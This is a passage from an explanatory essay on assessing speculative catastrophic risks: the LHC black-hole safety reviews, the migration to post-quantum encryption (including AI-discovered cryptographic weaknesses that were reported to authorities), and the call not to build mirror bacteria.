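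The collider's long run also went beyond what the review had covered. The published bounds were for 200 billion gold collisions over ten years. In the last run alone, one detector recorded 40 billion, twice the number originally planned for a whole year. The supernova bound rises with every gold collision. If all 300 trillion collisions had been between gold nuclei, it would have risen from 2 in 100 million to 3 in 100,000, or 180,000 expected deaths by Kent's arithmetic. Many were not, so the actual increase was smaller. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, complained that the laboratory had upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment. He also found that American law gave outsiders almost no way to make a court examine such a decision, and proposed that judges start hearing these cases.

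## The safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, 2003–2008

The Brookhaven reviewers had dismissed black holes with a short calculation, and in 1999 physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. But in 2001 two teams of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions, black holes might appear in the Large Hadron Collider, which was already under construction, as Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*.

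CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, was building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in a 27-kilometre circular tunnel near Geneva. Its designers wanted to collide protons head-on at a combined energy of 14 trillion electronvolts (14 TeV), roughly the energy of two mosquitoes bumping into each other, but concentrated in a space smaller than an atomic nucleus.

### Why extra dimensions matter

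Gravity between two particles is normally far too weak for a collision at the LHC to form a black hole. Some theorists suggested that it only appears weak because it spreads into extra dimensions of space, curled up too small for anyone to have noticed. At distances smaller than those dimensions, gravity would vary with distance r as

1 ÷ r^(D−2),

where D is the number of dimensions, counting time as one. In the familiar four dimensions, halving the distance makes gravity four times stronger. In six dimensions it makes gravity sixteen times stronger, so two quarks that came close enough might collapse into a black hole.

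For this to happen at LHC energies, the extra dimensions would need to be fairly large. Each would have a radius of about half a millimetre if there were two, 3.6 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) if there were three, and about the size of an atomic nucleus if there were seven. Giddings and Mangano (2008) wrote in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* that most physicists found the idea fascinating but somewhat unlikely.

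### Hawking radiation

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes lose mass by giving off particles, and that the smallest ones lose it fastest. A black hole made at the LHC would be so small that it should last only about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, less time than light takes to cross a proton.

CERN's first safety report on the LHC, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), relied on Hawking radiation to dismiss the danger from black holes. Only one of its six authors listed CERN as his institution. Another, Jes Madsen, had earlier strengthened the case against dangerous strangelets. A year later, according to Johnson, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned whether the radiation was certain to occur.

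Nobody has detected Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano conceded that Hawking's original derivation uses assumptions that apparently do not hold, although several other derivations give the same answer. They also had a more general reason to expect black holes to decay. In quantum mechanics, an object decays unless some conserved property, such as electric charge, prevents it. No such property would stop a black hole formed from quarks from turning back into quarks.

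These are good arguments, but relying on them alone would have been awkward, because physicists hoped to observe Hawking radiation with the LHC. Giddings, a theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Mangano, a physicist at CERN, therefore assumed that both arguments were wrong and asked what a black hole that never decayed would do.

### Why the Earth's survival is not enough

Cosmic rays have been making collisions at LHC energies since the Earth formed. The review that CERN published in 2008, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues' *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, counts them. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ sufficiently energetic cosmic rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's area in square centimetres and its age in seconds gives

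5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

collisions. The LHC's two largest detectors expected about 10¹⁷ each, so nature has already run the LHC's whole programme on Earth more than a hundred thousand times.

The natural collisions differ from the LHC's in speed, as collisions on the Moon differed from Brookhaven's. Black holes made by cosmic rays would travel at almost the speed of light, while the LHC's head-on collisions could produce slower ones. Most of these would still exceed 11 kilometres a second, the speed needed to escape the Earth, because the colliding quarks carry unequal shares of their protons' energy, but a few might be too slow to escape.

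Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge, since quarks are charged. If they kept it, electric forces would slow them down, and the difference in speed would not matter. The Earth could stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop heavier ones. Both bodies have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless or impossible to make.

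A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity. Giddings and Mangano estimated that it would have to cross about 3 million kilometres of material as dense as the Earth before slowing down, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter. Neutral black holes made by cosmic rays would therefore pass through the Earth, so its survival is no evidence that the slow ones the LHC might make would be harmless.

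A black hole could lose its charge by creating pairs of charged particles in the space around it. This relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation, and nobody has a consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but do not evaporate. Giddings and Mangano nevertheless assumed that a black hole could lose its charge without evaporating.

### How fast a trapped black hole would grow

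At first the black hole would be far smaller than a proton, and it would absorb only nuclei that came close enough for its gravity to overcome the electric forces holding them in place. Once the reach of its gravity exceeded the size of an atom, matter would flow into it at a rate limited by the speed of sound in the material.

The black hole's growth would slow sharply once its reach exceeded the size of the extra dimensions, because gravity has its ordinary, weak strength beyond that distance. The Earth would therefore last longer if the extra dimensions were smaller. If gravity returns to normal within 20 nanometres, the Earth would last more than 3 billion years with a black hole inside it, but it might last much less time if the extra dimensions are larger than that.

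Giddings and Mangano used the fastest plausible growth for the Earth and the slowest for stars, so that any mistake in these choices would make the danger look worse than it was:

| Dimensions, counting time | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| Five, with strongly curved space | About 300,000 years | Under 1,000 years (white dwarf) |
| Six | Tens of thousands of years | Under 1,000 years (white dwarf) |
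| Seven | 6 billion to over 80 billion years, depending on the black hole's mass | About 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| Eight or more | Over 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so only the cases with five or six dimensions would put the Earth at risk in that time.

### White dwarfs and neutron stars

To test those cases, Giddings and Mangano needed objects dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole. A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the Sun's mass in a ball the size of the Earth. By the same rough measure that gave 3 million kilometres for the Earth, a black hole would begin to slow within a couple of kilometres in a white dwarf, and in less than a tenth of a millimetre in a neutron star, which is denser still.

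Giddings and Mangano calculated how many black holes cosmic rays would make on a white dwarf, again with pessimistic assumptions. For example, they considered the case in which every cosmic ray is an iron nucleus, which makes fewer black holes than a single proton because its energy is divided among many particles. Even then, a white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. If there were five or six dimensions, the black holes would destroy a white dwarf of about the Sun's mass within a few thousand years.

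The two physicists listed eight suitable white dwarfs, with masses between 0.97 and 1.25 times the Sun's. They chose stars with weak magnetic fields because a strong field drains energy from cosmic rays before they reach the surface. The stars range in age from about 100 million to about 2.5 billion years, and four are at least a billion years old.

Luck is very unlikely to explain why these white dwarfs survived, because a star expected to trap thousands of black holes has practically no chance of trapping none. The Moon might have survived by luck if only one strangelet was expected to form there.

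Near the distance at which gravity returns to normal, the same black hole would take about 19,000 times longer to consume the Earth than to consume a white dwarf. If a white dwarf has survived for a billion years, the Earth should last at least

1,000,000,000 × 19,000 = 19 trillion years.

The white dwarfs rule out dangerous black holes wherever the extra dimensions affect gravity beyond about 1.5 nanometres. The Earth is at risk only if they affect it beyond 20 nanometres, so the argument allows for more than a tenfold error in that distance. The margin is smaller with seven dimensions, because a black hole might need 80 million years to consume a white dwarf and several of the listed stars are not much older than that. But in that case the Earth would be safe for at least 6 billion years.

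Neutron stars provide a separate but less secure check. Their magnetic fields are so strong that few cosmic rays reach the surface with enough energy to make black holes. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays could make neutral black holes in the companion, and some of these would fly into the neutron star, unaffected by its magnetic field. The number that reach it depends heavily on how many cosmic rays are protons, which astronomers did not know well.

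### CERN's review and the people who wrote it

Ellis and colleagues published their review in June 2008, a few months before the LHC started up. They concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. They relied on Giddings and Mangano's paper for the case of stable black holes. They also argued that the LHC was less likely than Brookhaven's collider to make strangelets, because its collisions would be at least as hot and its debris would contain a lower concentration of the particles needed to build one.

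John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann, four of the review's five authors, worked in CERN's theory division. The review lists the fifth, Igor Tkachev, at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow, although Johnson says all five worked in the division. Mangano had also co-written, with Giddings, the paper on which the review depended. Giddings was expecting a visiting position at CERN while he worked on that paper.

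CERN's governing council asked for a second opinion from its Scientific Policy Committee, whose members came from outside the laboratory. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* names a panel of five, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. The panel endorsed the conclusions. According to CERN's *The safety of the LHC*, professional bodies in the United States, Britain and Germany also endorsed them. These were serious checks, though nearly everyone qualified to make them belonged to a field whose members wanted the LHC to run.

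Johnson suspects that physicists settled on their conclusion before they had the argument for it. He points out that they replaced the safety argument each time someone weakened it, and that Ellis told a magazine in 2010 that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". Ellis explained that each new fear came back to the cosmic-ray argument, and that the community was still entitled to a demonstration. His confidence may have been justified, but someone that confident is badly placed to look for mistakes. Still, Giddings and Mangano's argument was much better than the one it replaced, so the criticism improved the safety case as well as exposing its weaknesses.

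The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga raised a further objection in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), which describes a black hole that decays slowly while absorbing matter and giving off harmful radiation. He argued that such an object would leave no trace that astronomers could see, so the survival of white dwarfs would not exclude it. He found no error in Giddings and Mangano's calculations and disputed only their starting assumptions. They replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). CERN says they showed that his scenario was inconsistent, while Johnson says they answered only some of Plaga's points.

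### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a more general problem. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, but people deciding whether to run an experiment need the probability of disaster overall. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) connected the two with a standard formula:

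P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is not.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Then

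P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million. The risk is a thousand times higher than the report stated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. With 6.5 billion people alive, the expected loss rises from 6.5 deaths to about 6,500. Making the report's own figure even smaller would change almost nothing.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is at the low end of an estimate that Ord and colleagues cite, which is that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They separate errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats rock. Castle Bravo's designers had the right theory but left a reaction out of their model. In 1999 NASA lost a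 Mars spacecraft to an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test because of a design fault. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the unit, said his staff had missed "some very simple balance of forces", and that four engineering reviews had missed it too.

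Applied to the LHC, the formula gives a demanding condition. If people would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, the probability of disaster has to stay below

1,000 ÷ 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015.

Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it bold to assume such a low figure without an argument for it, and concluded that the 2008 review should not be the final safety assessment.

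"Probing the Improbable" is weakest on P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which it acknowledges nobody knows how to estimate. If Giddings and Mangano had overestimated the ages of all eight white dwarfs, their argument would fail, but the LHC would be no more dangerous. For the Earth to be at risk, there would also have to be large extra dimensions, black holes that never evaporate, and some way for them to lose their charge. That makes a figure well below 0.15% plausible, though this too depends on theoretical judgement.

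Several independent arguments reduce the problem, because all of them would have to fail together. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for offering three: black holes should decay, those that did not decay should keep their charge, and white dwarfs and neutron stars would have revealed any dangerous neutral ones. Suppose the first two each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong and the argument from stars has a 1-in-100 chance. If they were independent, all three would fail together with probability

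0.001 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00000001.

However, the arguments about decay and charge rely on similar physics. If an error in the first gave the second an even chance of failing, the result would be

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.000005,

which is 500 times higher. The argument from stars adds the most protection because it depends on different evidence. Ord and colleagues also recommended that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that it is real, much as Francesco Calogero had proposed for Brookhaven. CERN did not set up an opposing team of this kind.

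### Disasters that nobody could observe

Ellis and colleagues also returned to the fear that a collision could tip empty space into a lower-energy state. They argued that if this were possible, cosmic rays would have caused it long ago, and the universe is still here. As at Brookhaven, the argument's weakness is that nobody could have survived to observe the opposite outcome. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

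The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for evidence without this bias in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). For black holes and strangelets, they used objects whose destruction would have left people alive to notice it. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in the past 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old. Giddings and Mangano's white dwarfs avoid the bias for the same reason.

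This does not work for a change in empty space, which would arrive at the speed of light, without warning. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such a disaster destroyed any given region once every billion years on average, the chance that a region survived for t billion years would be e^(−t). A region would be about 60 times more likely to last 5 billion years than 9.1 billion, so most observers should live on planets that formed much earlier than the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom compared the Earth's date with estimates of when habitable planets formed, and they concluded with 99.9% confidence that these disasters happen less than about once every billion years.

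To apply this to colliders, they took from the Brookhaven review the claim that nature makes dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times more often than an accelerator does. That gave an upper bound of

10⁻⁹ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻¹² a year.

Adrian Kent found a mistake in the first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper. Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* points out that a black hole passing through an empty region would not stop a planet from forming there later. The Earth's age therefore gives no information about the rate of most of the feared disasters. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him in a revised version, which uses the Earth's formation date only for changes in empty space, where the reasoning works. Kent also objected that the factor of 1,000 might be as low as 10 under the Brookhaven reviewers' more cautious assumptions. That would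 raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or about 0.65 expected deaths a year.

### The lawsuits

In 2008, Walter Wagner, whose letter had helped start the Brookhaven controversy, and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC from starting, as Physics World reported. The federal court dismissed the case that year for lack of jurisdiction. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with legal immunity in France and Switzerland, where the LHC is located. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, found that no lawsuit against the collider had produced a ruling on its safety, and he saw little prospect of one.

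The judges therefore never decided how to weigh a tiny chance of killing everyone against the value of an experiment, or whom to believe when almost every expert has an interest in the answer. Johnson thinks courts could make progress without settling the physics by asking whether the underlying theory has been stable, whether the scientists have made careless mistakes, and whether the reviewers were independent. These are sensible questions for a judge, but the LHC would have done badly on several of them even though the physical case for its safety was strong.

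### What operation since 2010 shows

The LHC collided protons at up to 8 TeV in its first run and at 13 TeV from 2015. No disaster has followed, which is evidence against anything that would destroy the Earth quickly. But it is almost no evidence about the black holes that Giddings and Mangano studied, because even the fastest would take tens of thousands of years to consume the planet. A clean record also gives little assurance about the future, since by the rule of three, a run without a disaster is still compatible with up to three expected disasters in another run of the same length.

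The LHC's measurements are more useful than the mere absence of a disaster. CERN reports that the first collisions between heavy nuclei confirmed the main assumptions behind its argument about strangelets. The detectors have also found no sign of evaporating black holes. This makes it less likely that the LHC can produce black holes, but it leaves Hawking radiation untested, because testing it would require a black hole to observe.

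These results apply only to the energies the LHC has reached. When physicists proposed a 100 TeV collider, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the black-hole analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, with new calculations of how many black holes the Earth would trap and what would happen to white dwarfs and neutron stars.

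## Replacing encryption before a quantum computer can break it

Cryptographers know that a large quantum computer would break most of the encryption that protects the internet, but nobody has built one. The collider reviewers had the opposite problem, because their machine was about to run and they were asking whether it could cause a speculative disaster. Cryptographers began organising a replacement for the vulnerable encryption in 2016, and the last official American deadline for retiring the old methods is 2035.

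### Public keys and Shor's algorithm

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a matching private key, which is needed to unlock it. Digital signatures use similar mathematics: the owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A web browser uses public-key methods to check a site's identity and agree on a shared key, which a faster cipher then uses to encrypt everything else.

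RSA, a public-key method from 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but no known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from a typical product of 617 digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography, also common, relies on a related problem. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but people trust them because decades of attempts to solve them have failed.

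In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could solve both. His method for factoring looks for a repeating cycle, which is easy to see with a small number such as 15. Take the powers of 7, divide each by 15 and keep the remainder. The results are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again, so the cycle has length 4. Now raise 7 to half that length:

7² = 49.

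The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50. The largest factor 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest factor 50 shares with 15 is 5. Multiplying these factors gives 3 × 5 = 15.

For a 617-digit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and Shor found a way to make the wrong cycle lengths largely cancel out. Quantum computers have a much smaller advantage against ciphers that use a single shared key. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, will continue to approve shared-key ciphers that are strong enough, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026).

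Johnson (2026) noted on 6 December, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, that no quantum computer can yet break real encryption. Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers need many of them to build one reliable qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a standard RSA key would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, cut the figure to under a million qubits running for less than a week. The estimated number of qubits fell more than twentyfold because of better methods, with no change in the assumed quality of the hardware, so tracking only the size of the machines would have missed this progress.

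### Data recorded now can be read later

The main argument for acting early is that an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer is available. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already recording messages for this purpose. Stored messages in other kinds of code have been read long after they were sent. American codebreakers read some Soviet telegrams from the 1940s years after collecting them, which was possible because the Soviets had reused pages of keys meant to be used only once.

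A government that postpones new encryption loses a little more protection every day, because it cannot take back the encrypted data that others have already copied. The physicists at Brookhaven and CERN could postpone a collision without losing any protection.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this into a rule. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. Act now if

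x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 25 years, needs 5 years to change its systems, and expects the machine in 15. Then

25 + 5 = 30 > 15.

Records sent just before the change, in year 5, must stay secret until year 30, but anyone who copied them can read them from year 15. To avoid any exposure, the hospital should have finished ten years ago. A company whose messages must stay secret for only two years has a total of 2 + 5 = 7 years, so it could wait eight years before starting.

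An organisation can work out x and y for itself, but it has to take z from experts, who disagree. The rule treats z as a single date, though it is a range of possible dates. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings from companies such as Microsoft that a capable machine might appear within five years. If one arrived in late 2031, an American agency that finished its switch at the end of 2030 would have kept its last messages under the old encryption secret for less than a year.

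Signatures are usually less urgent. A forger needs the machine at the moment of the forgery, so recording old signatures does not help.

### NIST's public competition

Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers but uses mathematical problems that no known quantum method solves quickly. NIST began choosing among such methods in 2016, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a page from the agency's cybersecurity centre. It accepted 69 entries from around the world and published them so that anyone could try to break them. The entrants attacked one another's work, and NIST dropped the losers over several rounds. In August 2024 it issued its first three standards:

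- ML-KEM, for agreeing on a shared key;
- ML-DSA, for signatures;
- SLH-DSA, a bulkier signature method that uses different mathematics, as a reserve.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is hard without knowing the secret used to build the grid.

In its competition, NIST invited the people most capable of breaking the candidates to try. The Apollo quarantine had no comparable test, because NASA refused to use a live germ to test its laboratory. But the people attacking NIST's candidates had only ordinary computers, so they could work out quantum attacks only on paper.

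The deadlines have since moved earlier. NIST's 2024 draft plan would have discouraged the old methods after 2030 and banned them from its standards after 2035. The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), came out in October, four months after a presidential order set earlier dates for the government's most sensitive systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) also describes a purchasing rule for national security systems.

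| Date | American requirement |
|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | New national security purchases must use quantum-resistant methods |
| By 31 December 2030 | Federal agencies must use new methods to agree on keys in their most sensitive systems |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every key size, so anyone still using them does so at their own risk |
| By 31 December 2031 | The same federal systems must use new signatures |
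| After 2035 | NIST no longer allows the old public-key methods |

Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain have set milestones between 2028 and 2030, and Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft are aiming for 2029.

### Two candidates that ordinary computers broke

In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, published an attack on Rainbow, one of NIST's three finalists for digital signatures. He could recover a private key for its smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop. That July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE, a key-agreement method that NIST had advanced to another round only weeks earlier. Their program took about an hour on a single processor core.

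SIKE's users had to publish some extra information about their secret. Cryptographers had believed this information was harmless, but Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover the key from it. This was an argument error, since the theorem was older than SIKE and the people studying SIKE had not seen that it applied.

Both methods were meant to protect against a future machine but would have left their users open to attack by existing ones, so anyone who had switched to either alone would have been worse off than by doing nothing. NIST had taken fifteen candidates into its third round in 2020, after more than two years of public attempts to break them, and at least two of the fifteen (13%) were then broken by existing computers. That is far above 1 in 100, the top of the range that Ord and colleagues cited for flawed scientific papers. The methods that became standards had been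 studied more than SIKE, so their risk is probably lower, but nobody can say by how much.

Years without a break are also weaker evidence of security than they sound. Cryptographers had known the idea behind SIKE since 2011, eleven years before it was broken. By the rule of three, eleven years without a break exclude only a yearly chance of a break above about 27%. For a method that has stood for fifty years, the limit is 6%.

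In July 2026 a third candidate, the signature method HAWK, proved vulnerable while NIST was still evaluating it. This time an AI model found the attack, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK. The model took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. As the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack runs in a few hours against a reduced version of HAWK, so anyone can check it by running the code. No real system was using HAWK, so the competition had again exposed a weakness before deployment.

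### Using the old and new methods together

The usual protection against another failure like SIKE's is a hybrid, in which two computers agree on one secret using an old method and another using a new one, then mix both into the key they use. An attacker has to break both methods to read the message.

Suppose that, over the years a message must stay secret, there is a 30% chance that a quantum computer breaks the old method and a 5% chance that someone breaks the new one. If the two are independent, the chance of losing both is

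0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

A 2019 trial shows the benefit of pairing a new encryption method with an established one. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE, which was designed to resist quantum computers, on real web traffic in combination with an elliptic-curve method. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, recorded traffic from the trial was still as safe as ordinary traffic from 2019. If the companies had used SIKE alone, anyone with a copy of that traffic could have read it.

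NIST's guidance allows hybrids of old and new encryption for particularly sensitive systems, though they require more computing. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, notes that the guidance also confirms a way for products with hybrid key agreement to pass federal security testing. Hybrids add complexity, and engineers will eventually have to remove the old method. These drawbacks still seem small for long-lived data, given how young the new methods are.

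### The case against hurrying

In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems to the new methods, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Companies will also have to pay to switch, and some old equipment cannot take new software. The new methods also use more data. By Regenscheid's figures, the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for an RSA signature of similar strength, and a browser may check several signatures each time it opens a site.

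Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, doubts that a quantum computer able to break encryption is coming. In 2025 he and Stephan Neuhaus matched the published records for quantum factoring using a home computer from the early 1980s, an abacus and a dog. They argued that the records resembled stage magic, because the experimenters had chosen numbers that were easy to factor or had done most of the work beforehand.

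Factoring records are a poor measure of danger, even though the skeptics are right about them. Quantum computers need error correction to factor large numbers, so progress will look negligible until error correction works well, and could then be rapid. A better argument for patience is that the first machines would be slow. Gidney's design would need most of a week to break each RSA key, so it could break fewer than a hundred a year. Modern browsers set up a fresh key for each connection, so an attacker with one such machine could not decrypt a large store of recorded traffic all at once. Diplomats and weapons designers would have reason to worry well before most people would.

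Haste also carries risk. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), an explanation from the security firm Trail of Bits, warned users of the new methods that they were more likely to lose secrets through a mistake made while rushing to change keys than through the newly published attack.

### The findings of December 2026

Ryan was writing about the first of two discoveries that news reports soon conflated. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that in theory solves the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than any earlier method. The advantage appears only for enormous lattices. The standards use structures of size 256, 512 or 1,024, and at those sizes the new algorithm is much slower than known attacks. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*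 that a panel of 21 cryptographers estimated that breaking the encryption in use would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. Anthropic said it was now somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, and the panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack.

The second discovery concerns the encryption that people are trying to replace. On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA still told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up replacing their encryption immediately. British officials confirmed that the problem was real.

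Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies are withholding their methods and have moved up the replacement of their own encryption, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

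Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found that other specialists saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. These views are compatible, because a weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical.

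### A safeguard against a different hazard

The people who started the replacement in 2016 were preparing for quantum computers, but a new kind of mathematician arrived first. Their work still helps because it produced methods that do not depend on factoring or elliptic curves, and those methods are already widely used. One of them, ML-KEM, protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages on Signal and iMessage. NIST took eight years to get from its call for entries to its first standards. If it had waited for evidence of a weakness and started in December 2026, it would have produced a standard in late 2034 at the same pace.

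The benefit exists whether or not Gutmann is right about quantum computers, but its size depends on what the companies found. If the weaknesses only reduce the old methods' margin of safety, longer keys might have been enough. If they lead to a practical attack, having a replacement ready will have prevented several years of exposure. In Mosca's rule, z would then be the time until the first working attack of any kind, which could be much shorter than the quantum forecasts.

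Some of this was luck, because the organisers chose problems that resist quantum computers, and nothing guaranteed that the same problems would also resist AI. HAWK did not resist it, and the lattice papers show that the models can also make progress on the mathematics behind the two main standards. Past resistance to human cryptographers is weak evidence of resistance to AI, just as the Shuttle's warm-weather launches were weak evidence that it could launch safely after a freezing night. Hybrids also give less protection than the 1.5% calculated above implies if one source of new mathematics can weaken both halves, which is the kind of common-cause failure that reactor analysts learned to look for.

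Green was more hopeful after the HAWK result. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing new ones and can discard the bad ones. That holds for methods still under evaluation, such as HAWK, but is less comforting for ML-KEM, which billions of devices may soon depend on. NIST has picked a lattice-free backup, HQC, but its standard is still unfinished, as Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out.

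The more dependable gain is practice in replacing encryption. To meet the deadlines, organisations have to find out where they use encryption and build systems that can accept a different method later. That preparation would help whether the encryption was broken by a quantum computer, an AI discovery or another forgotten theorem. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its new standards, but urged a faster transition. The next day, according to *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026), it was considering earlier retirement dates for the old methods. None of this can protect messages that someone has already copied in their old encrypted form.

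## The call not to build mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, urged the world not to build mirror bacteria, which do not exist, because the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not stop them. Cryptographers had faced a similar problem when they could not stop anyone from building a quantum computer, but they could begin replacing the encryption it would break. Immune systems cannot be replaced, so the scientists asked that the bacteria not be built at all.

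Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* in 2024, with a 299-page technical report. They warned that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, a property called chirality, or handedness. The two forms have the same parts but are not interchangeable, just as a left glove does not fit a right hand. In all known life, the sugars in DNA and RNA are right-handed, and the amino acids that make up proteins are left-handed, except for one that is symmetrical.

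A mirror bacterium would be a cell whose proteins, DNA and other handed molecules were all mirror images of the natural forms. Its parts would fit one another, so by itself it should work as well as an ordinary bacterium. But most interactions between living things depend on one molecule binding to another, and a receptor shaped for one form of a molecule usually binds to its mirror image poorly or not at all.

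Existing life cannot evolve into mirror life, because evolution works in small steps and the change would require reversing the handedness of its molecules all at once. There is therefore no natural precedent like the cosmic-ray collisions that reassured physicists about the safety of colliders.

Individual mirror molecules already exist. Chemists reported the first mirror protein in 1992, and drug developers like such molecules because the body breaks them down slowly. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, describe a test in which mirror DNA left in pond water was still readable a year later, while ordinary DNA lasted a day.

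### How the enthusiasts changed their minds

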